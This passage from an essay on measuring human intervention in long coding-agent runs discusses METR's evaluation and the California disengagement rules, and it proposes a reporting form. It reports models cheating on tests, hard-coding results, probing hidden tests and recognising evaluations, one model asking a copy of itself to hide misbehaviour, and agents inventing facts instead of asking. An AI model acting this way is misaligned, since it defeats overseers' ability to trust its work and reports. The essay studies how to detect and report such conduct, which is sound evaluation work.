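| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

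METR usually counts cheating as failure. This suits anyone who wants working software, since a program that copies the expected answer won't work on other inputs. But it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means, including cheating.

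METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The rate of cheating may depend on how METR worded the instructions. The lowest figure also assumes that METR caught all the cheating, because any it missed counts as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because the post drew on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

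### Logs too long to read

METR could argue about cheating only because it had found some in the logs. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the log of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Much of a log is repeated text, but reading even a tenth of those tokens would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

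Evaluators use language models to read the logs of unattended runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language-model tool called Docent to search 1,634 of the logs, from three of the benchmarks, for specific kinds of behaviour.

The search found problems that weren't visible in the scores. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents had hard-coded plausible-looking results to pass the tests. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so some failures weren't entirely the agents' fault. On a customer service benchmark, the researchers found from the logs that one harness gave the agent real test questions as examples, and they had to discard those runs after paying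 for them.

Docent was checked by reading a sample of the logs it had flagged. This measures how many of its warnings are right, but not how many problems it misses. Suppose a log-reading tool flags 100 of 10,000 steps and a person confirms 90 of them. The person then reads 300 random unflagged steps and finds no problems. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9,900 unflagged steps, or 99, could still be problems, so the tool may have caught fewer than half of the real problems.

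A log reader also has to know what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their trial runs and asked it to improve the harness. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

Publishing the logs costs little money and lets outsiders search for what the evaluators missed, but it isn't always possible. Kirgis and colleagues had to withhold one set of logs because the original paper was still unpublished.

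Even a perfect review after a run comes too late to prevent harm during it. Agents in AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues decided to monitor future runs live after they missed the invented phone number in the App Store run. Live monitoring can stop such actions before they take effect, but someone has to be available to respond to warnings, which uses some of the time an unattended run is supposed to save.

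### Tests, websites and agents that recognise an evaluation

Letting the agent test its own work takes much less effort than any of this, and it helps. In the leaderboard study, agents that took explicit steps to check their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though better agents may check more often. But an agent's tests give other people only weak evidence that the work is correct. In METR's 2025 review, 14 of the 15 pull requests lacked adequate tests for major parts of the work, including all four that passed the maintainers' tests.

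Tests that other people write and hide from the agent catch more problems. But someone has to write them for every new task, and GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered hidden tests by submitting unfinished work. A pipeline that allows many submissions and reports the result of each one can reveal its tests to the agent.

Agents with web access can also look up solutions. In METR's 2025 study, the agent several times found the maintainers' solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the web keeps filling up with solutions and hints, so a later agent could do better at the same task without being more capable. Cutting off the web would prevent this but make the test less like real work. FrontierCode allows ordinary internet use and gives zero to runs that consult pages with solutions, so a person or program has to check what each agent read.

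The agent can also change between runs. The leaderboard study found that some companies replace the model behind a name without telling their customers, so a team that repeats a run to check a result may be testing a different model.

Some models also recognise that they are being evaluated. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. Kapoor and colleagues think hiding a test from such models is increasingly hopeless, so they tell the agent about it. This is sensible for measuring capability, because the app ends up in the store whether or not the agent knew about the test. But it doesn't show how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody will check.

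OpenAI monitored agents in ordinary use inside the company and told METR what it found, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI caught these incidents. It also warns that a later model that shows far fewer of them may have learned to avoid detection, and that outsiders can't rule this out without deep access to the company's systems.

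### Defects that appear after release

Some defects can't be found by examining the finished product. In one of the CRUX research runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's stored code. The graders read the paper, so they had no reason to notice the token. The researchers found it in the logs, but in an ordinary project an attacker might find it first.

Code review is the usual check, but reviewers now leave fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts review comments per thousand lines of code in merged pull requests. In June 2026, there were 1.44 for pull requests involving AI and 1.82 for others. Both figures are less than half the rate for non-AI pull requests in early 2024. These counts don't show whether the code needs fewer comments or reviewers are reading it less closely.

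If reviewers are reading less closely, some repair work happens after the release instead of before it, when it is harder to trace to the run that caused it. The tennis club's page might pass every test and review in March, then double-book a court in the busiest week of June. By then the team will have recorded the run as unattended, with no repair work.

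## How to report an intervention rate honestly

Companies that test self-driving cars published intervention rates years before coding agents existed. From 2014, California required them to report each time a test car left autonomous mode on public roads, an event the state calls a disengagement. Journalists, campaigners and the companies themselves used these reports to judge whose cars drove best, although the reports were poorly suited to this. In April 2026, California replaced them with other measures.

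### How California defined a disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, required companies testing cars with a driver to report each time autonomous mode was switched off because a failure of the technology was detected, or because the driver had to take immediate manual control to operate the car safely. For driverless cars, companies had to report any deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. For each disengagement, they had to explain the cause in plain language and state the type of road and who initiated it. They also had to report each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode.

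The word "required" left a lot to the companies' judgement. If a driver grabs the wheel because a van ahead is swerving, nobody knows at the time whether the car would have braked by itself. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that test drivers learn to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable. Waymo therefore replayed takeovers in a simulator and found that some were unnecessary, while in others the car would have hit something. Templeton adds that during tests the software often disengages itself because of an internal warning it could have handled safely.

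Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, announced that it had averaged one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report. The word "reportable" suggests that Cruise had other disengagements it didn't report. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt had said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Under the text of the rule, a courtesy takeover isn't a disengagement. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the reports, claims in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

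Apple's reported disengagement rate fell by about 99% from 2018 to 2019. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018 and 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles for 2019, or about 8.5 per 1,000. It's hard to believe that Apple's cars became a hundred times better in a year. A change in what the company counted or where it drove could account for much of the difference.

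### Why miles per disengagement misled people

In California in 2018, Waymo's cars drove 11,017 miles per disengagement (Waymo, 2019) and Cruise's drove 5,205 (The Robot Report). This gap doesn't show that Waymo's cars were twice as good, because Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco, which it considered much harder than the Silicon Valley suburbs where Waymo mainly drove.

Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once per 10,000 suburban miles and once per 2,000 city miles. The company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs would report about 7,100 miles per disengagement, while the one that does 90% in the city would report about 2,200. That gap is wider than the one between Waymo and Cruise, so the choice of roads could explain their whole difference, though this example doesn't prove that it did.

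Waymo and Cruise each promoted their disengagement rates at one time and dismissed the measure at another. Waymo publicised its 2018 rate as a 50% improvement, but a year later it said that disengagements gave no relevant insights into what its cars could do, as Claims Journal (2020) reports. Cruise's Vogt said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, but a year later Cruise was advertising its 28,520 miles per disengagement. Both companies had an interest in the matter, but their criticism of the measure was mostly right.

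The reports also left out a lot of driving. The DMV's figures for the year to November 2025, released in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), exclude simulations, private roads, other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit. The last exclusion matters most for Waymo, the most advanced company. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but reported only about 3.3 million test miles for 2025. Anthropic's usage studies have a similar gap for agents that run from scripts.

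The DMV warned in the same release that the reports weren't designed for comparing companies, but people continued to judge companies by them. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Comparing a company with its own past is fairer than comparing it with a rival. With 103 disengagements in the first year and 244 in the second, the drop is also unlikely to be due to chance. But Nuro might have moved to harder roads, tested newer software or counted more strictly, and the two averages can't show which.

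### What California requires now

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every time a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Reports are now monthly and give the time, coordinates and cause of each takeover. This duty began 120 days after the regulations took effect, or in late August 2026 if they took effect on the day the DMV adopted them.

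Software teams could copy two reporting rules. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, so they can't use the simulation to remove it from the count. If there were no failures, they must also say so, so that readers don't mistake a missing report for a zero.

The DMV dropped disengagements because routine takeovers obscured the failures it cared about. Car companies had argued for the change, but it has a drawback. If software that is working as designed pulls out in front of a bus and the driver stops it, the company could argue that the driver wasn't responding to a malfunction. The old definition clearly covered this case, since safety required the driver to take over.

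Companies must also report crashes, miles driven, hard braking during tests, and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane until somebody drives or retrieves them. These reports make the takeover count harder to manipulate, because if a company told its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, some of the delays would probably lead to hard braking or crashes.

These counts still omit some help from remote assistants. If an assistant advises a car that needs help, and the car keeps control and then drives on, the company doesn't have to report a takeover or a stuck car. The equivalent in software is answering an agent's question, which does count as an intervention.

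### Where the comparison with software fails

A software team also has to decide which human actions count, usually does the counting itself, and can improve its rate by choosing easy tasks. Vogt criticized the disengagement reports for pushing companies to do the same by testing in easier places.

But a mile is always the same distance, and anyone with the right data can compare suburban miles with suburban miles. Software has no unit like this. One run may produce a breathing app in 45 minutes and another a design tool in 25 hours. Dividing by hours or tool calls doesn't solve the problem, because both depend on how the agent works. Two teams can compare their rates meaningfully only if their agents did the same tasks or tasks of similar difficulty.

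Self-driving cars and coding agents are also supervised differently. California requires test drivers to monitor the road and be able to take over immediately, so a dangerous mistake will usually lead to a takeover or an accident. Coding agents often work with nobody watching, and their mistakes can stay hidden for months. A report of an intervention rate for software should therefore include information about repairs and later defects.

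Software makes it easier to find out whether an intervention was necessary. A team that saves the state of a run before each intervention can restart the agent from that point several times without help and see how often it recovers. This could settle some arguments about which interventions were avoidable, but it wouldn't work for parts of a run that involve Apple's reviewers or anyone else outside the team's control.

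### Advice from the App Store experiment

Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators reporting on long agent runs to state what they are measuring and what the result implies. In their view, the browser and compiler projects didn't do this clearly enough. They base their advice on their own experiment and the ten earlier projects they surveyed.

They also recommend specifying before the run what help people may give, and how much. A team that decides afterwards which help was acceptable will be tempted to excuse whatever the agent needed. During the run, the evaluators should record when, why and how people step in.

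Kapoor and colleagues treat cost as a main result because agents often achieve more with a larger budget. Cost also depends on settings that have little to do with the agent's ability, such as the five-minute checks in the App Store run, which were six times as frequent as OpenClaw's default. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs so that outsiders can check the account of a run.

This advice is for evaluations with one or a few runs. It doesn't cover how to calculate a rate or handle abandoned attempts, so a team that publishes a rate has to explain both.

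### A reporting form

Here is a form that combines their advice with the lessons from California. The entries describe the team from the earlier example, whose agent built twenty small applications. All the entries are invented, but the counts of runs and interventions match the earlier example.

| Line | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Task and stopping rule | Build and release a small booking application from a written request. Twenty runs, fixed in advance. Each ends at release or when a fourth intervention hasn't led to one. |
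| Every attempt | 20 runs: 17 released, 3 abandoned. Three trial runs beforehand, all with interventions. |
| Cost | $600 in model fees |
| Setup work | 25 hours, including the trial runs |
| Interventions by class | 21 in all: 8 answers, 5 corrections, 3 logins, 3 restarts, 2 approvals required by company policy. These took 4 hours, and watching took another 5. |
| Exclusions | None |
| Unit of the rate | Runs. 12 of 20 (60%) ended in a release without intervention. 1.05 interventions per run. |
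| 95% interval | 36% to 81% |
| Repair work | 17 hours |
| Defects found later | Within 60 days, serious defects in 3 of the 17 released applications, 2 of them from runs without interventions |
| Who counted | An engineer on the team, from the complete log. A colleague outside the team classified the interventions separately and agreed on 17 of 21. |

Readers need to know the task to judge whether the rate is relevant to their own work. They also need to know the stopping rule, because the team could otherwise end a bad run early or stop the whole series after a lucky streak.

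Trial runs don't belong in the rate if the team changed the harness between them, but readers should know how many there were. Including these three would lower the share of clean runs from 60% to 52% (12 of 23). A team that made no trial runs should write "none", following California's rule about zeros.

The intervention count reflects only a small part of the human work. Setup, watching, interventions and repair took 51 hours in total, or three hours per released application. The 21 interventions took only four of those hours, so halving them would save about two hours, or 4% of the total.

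Exclusions need their own line because they can change the headline rate even when nobody is being dishonest. Suppose that in two of the three runs with a single intervention, that intervention was an approval required by company policy. If the team excluded required approvals, it could report 14 clean runs out of 20, or 70%. Both figures are defensible, but readers need to know which one they are seeing. The classes should also include "unclear", because otherwise the person counting has to guess. Zhong and Zhu have such a category for failures whose cause nobody can confidently identify.

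The team should state the rate's unit and publish the counts as well as the percentage, so that readers can calculate other rates. If some runs last ten times as long as others, the team should also report the length of each run.

The interval shows how much the result could differ by chance. Its lower end is 36%, below the 39% given earlier for the same runs, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. A second team with 16 clean runs out of 20 would have an interval of 56% to 94%, and the difference between the two teams could easily be due to chance. The interval doesn't correct for easy tasks or unlogged interventions.

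A report has to count later defects over a fixed period after release, because otherwise a team that publishes quickly will look better than one that waits. Sixty days is a compromise, and it would miss a page released in March that first double-books a court in June. In the form, 2 of the 12 runs without an intervention produced seriously defective applications, so only 10 of 20 runs (50%) ended in a release with neither an intervention nor a known serious defect.

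The last line matters because classifying interventions involves judgement, and the person doing it may want a good result. A second opinion shows readers that about a fifth of the labels are disputable, though it doesn't make the classification correct.

### The cost of filling it in

Small teams may object that they don't have time for this. The harness can automatically log much of what the form needs, but somebody has to track hours, classify interventions and check for defects two months later. The DMV faced similar complaints about its new rules. It had planned to make companies describe everything that contributed to each hard-braking event, but dropped the requirement because it would have taken too much manual work. Companies now fill in a standard template, and the DMV can request details about particular incidents.

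A software team could do the same by publishing the numbers and keeping the explanations available for anyone who questions them. It could also have the second person classify a sample of the interventions. I would be more reluctant to drop repair hours, but no general rule fits. A team that doesn't plan to use the software has nothing to repair, while for a customer, repair hours may be the largest cost on the form.

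### Logs that contain secrets

Logs can contain passwords, customer data and unreleased code, so publishing them in full would often be irresponsible and sometimes illegal. California requires companies to mark what they consider confidential, justify the redactions and submit a redacted version. Its DMV can also have outside experts review a company's safety case under a duty of confidentiality.

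A software team can publish a log that marks each removal and keeps the time, reason and form of every intervention. If even this reveals too much, an outside reader can check the full log and confirm the counts. Marking removals matters because a selective record can mislead people more than a missing one. For example, according to the State Assembly's account, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian.

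### The incentive not to ask

A more serious objection is that publishing a rate turns it into a target. The easiest way to reduce interventions is to make the agent ask fewer questions, whether or not it has the information it needs.

Whether an agent should ask depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let *a* be the time a person needs to answer, *c* the time needed to repair a wrong guess, and *p* the chance that the guess is wrong. Guessing costs *pc* on average, so asking saves time when

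$$pc > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a}{c}$$

If an answer takes five minutes and repairing a wrong guess takes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a one in twelve chance of being wrong. But if the report counts only interventions, it leaves out the repair time, and guessing always looks better. Wrong guesses can also do harm beyond lost time, so an agent shouldn't guess whether it may delete a customer's records, even if it would probably be right.

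The incentive can reach the agent in several ways. The evaluators' instructions may have created it in the App Store run. A company could also train a model to finish tasks with few interventions, which would reward successful guesses. A team could even create the incentive unintentionally by trying five versions of a harness and keeping the one with the fewest interventions, which may just be the one that asks least. The target can also affect people, who might hesitate to correct an agent because doing so would spoil the team's record.

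It is best to report the intervention rate beside the quality of the output. Suppose a new harness raises the number of runs completed without intervention from 12 to 15 out of 20, but the number that are also free of serious defects falls from 10 to 8. The higher completion count suggests progress, but the drop is a reason to look for places where the pipeline guessed badly instead of asking for help. Problems that disappear from one count can turn up in another, which is also why California's reports on hard braking and crashes are useful together.

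It also helps to list people's answers to the agent's questions separately from their corrections. Fewer corrections are usually a good sign, but an agent that asks fewer questions may be making decisions it should have left to a person. A reviewer can look for such decisions by reading part of the log, which is how the invented phone number was found. Reviewers will disagree about some of these decisions, so they belong in a separate list instead of the intervention count.

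Evaluators could also tell the agent that an invented fact counts against it at least as much as a needless question. This seems sensible, but it could make the agent ask too many questions. None of these measures removes the incentive completely. Defect counts can also become targets, and a team can keep them low by not looking hard for defects.

### If there is only one run

A team that can afford only one run can use a shorter form without a rate or an interval. The App Store run is a good example:

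| Line | Entry for the App Store run |
|---|---|
| What the run tests | Whether an agent can publish a simple iPhone app, apart from the steps reserved for people |
| Attempts | One full run, after two trial runs that didn't involve Apple's submission process |
| Human time | Eight hours of setup; no figure for interventions or daily checks |
| Every intervention | A login, a two-factor dialog, a restart, help finding credentials, and approval of the release |
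| Questions the agent should have asked | Which phone number to give Apple |
| Cost | About $50 for setup and $1,000 for the run |
| Known faults | A sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot |
| Log and counting | The researchers counted the interventions and released the log |

With so few interventions, listing them takes less work than classifying them and lets readers decide which were avoidable. The entry for human time shows what the researchers could add next time.

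If a team did one run and nobody intervened, it should write "one run, no interventions" rather than "100% autonomous". The percentage sounds like a success rate, which one run can't establish.
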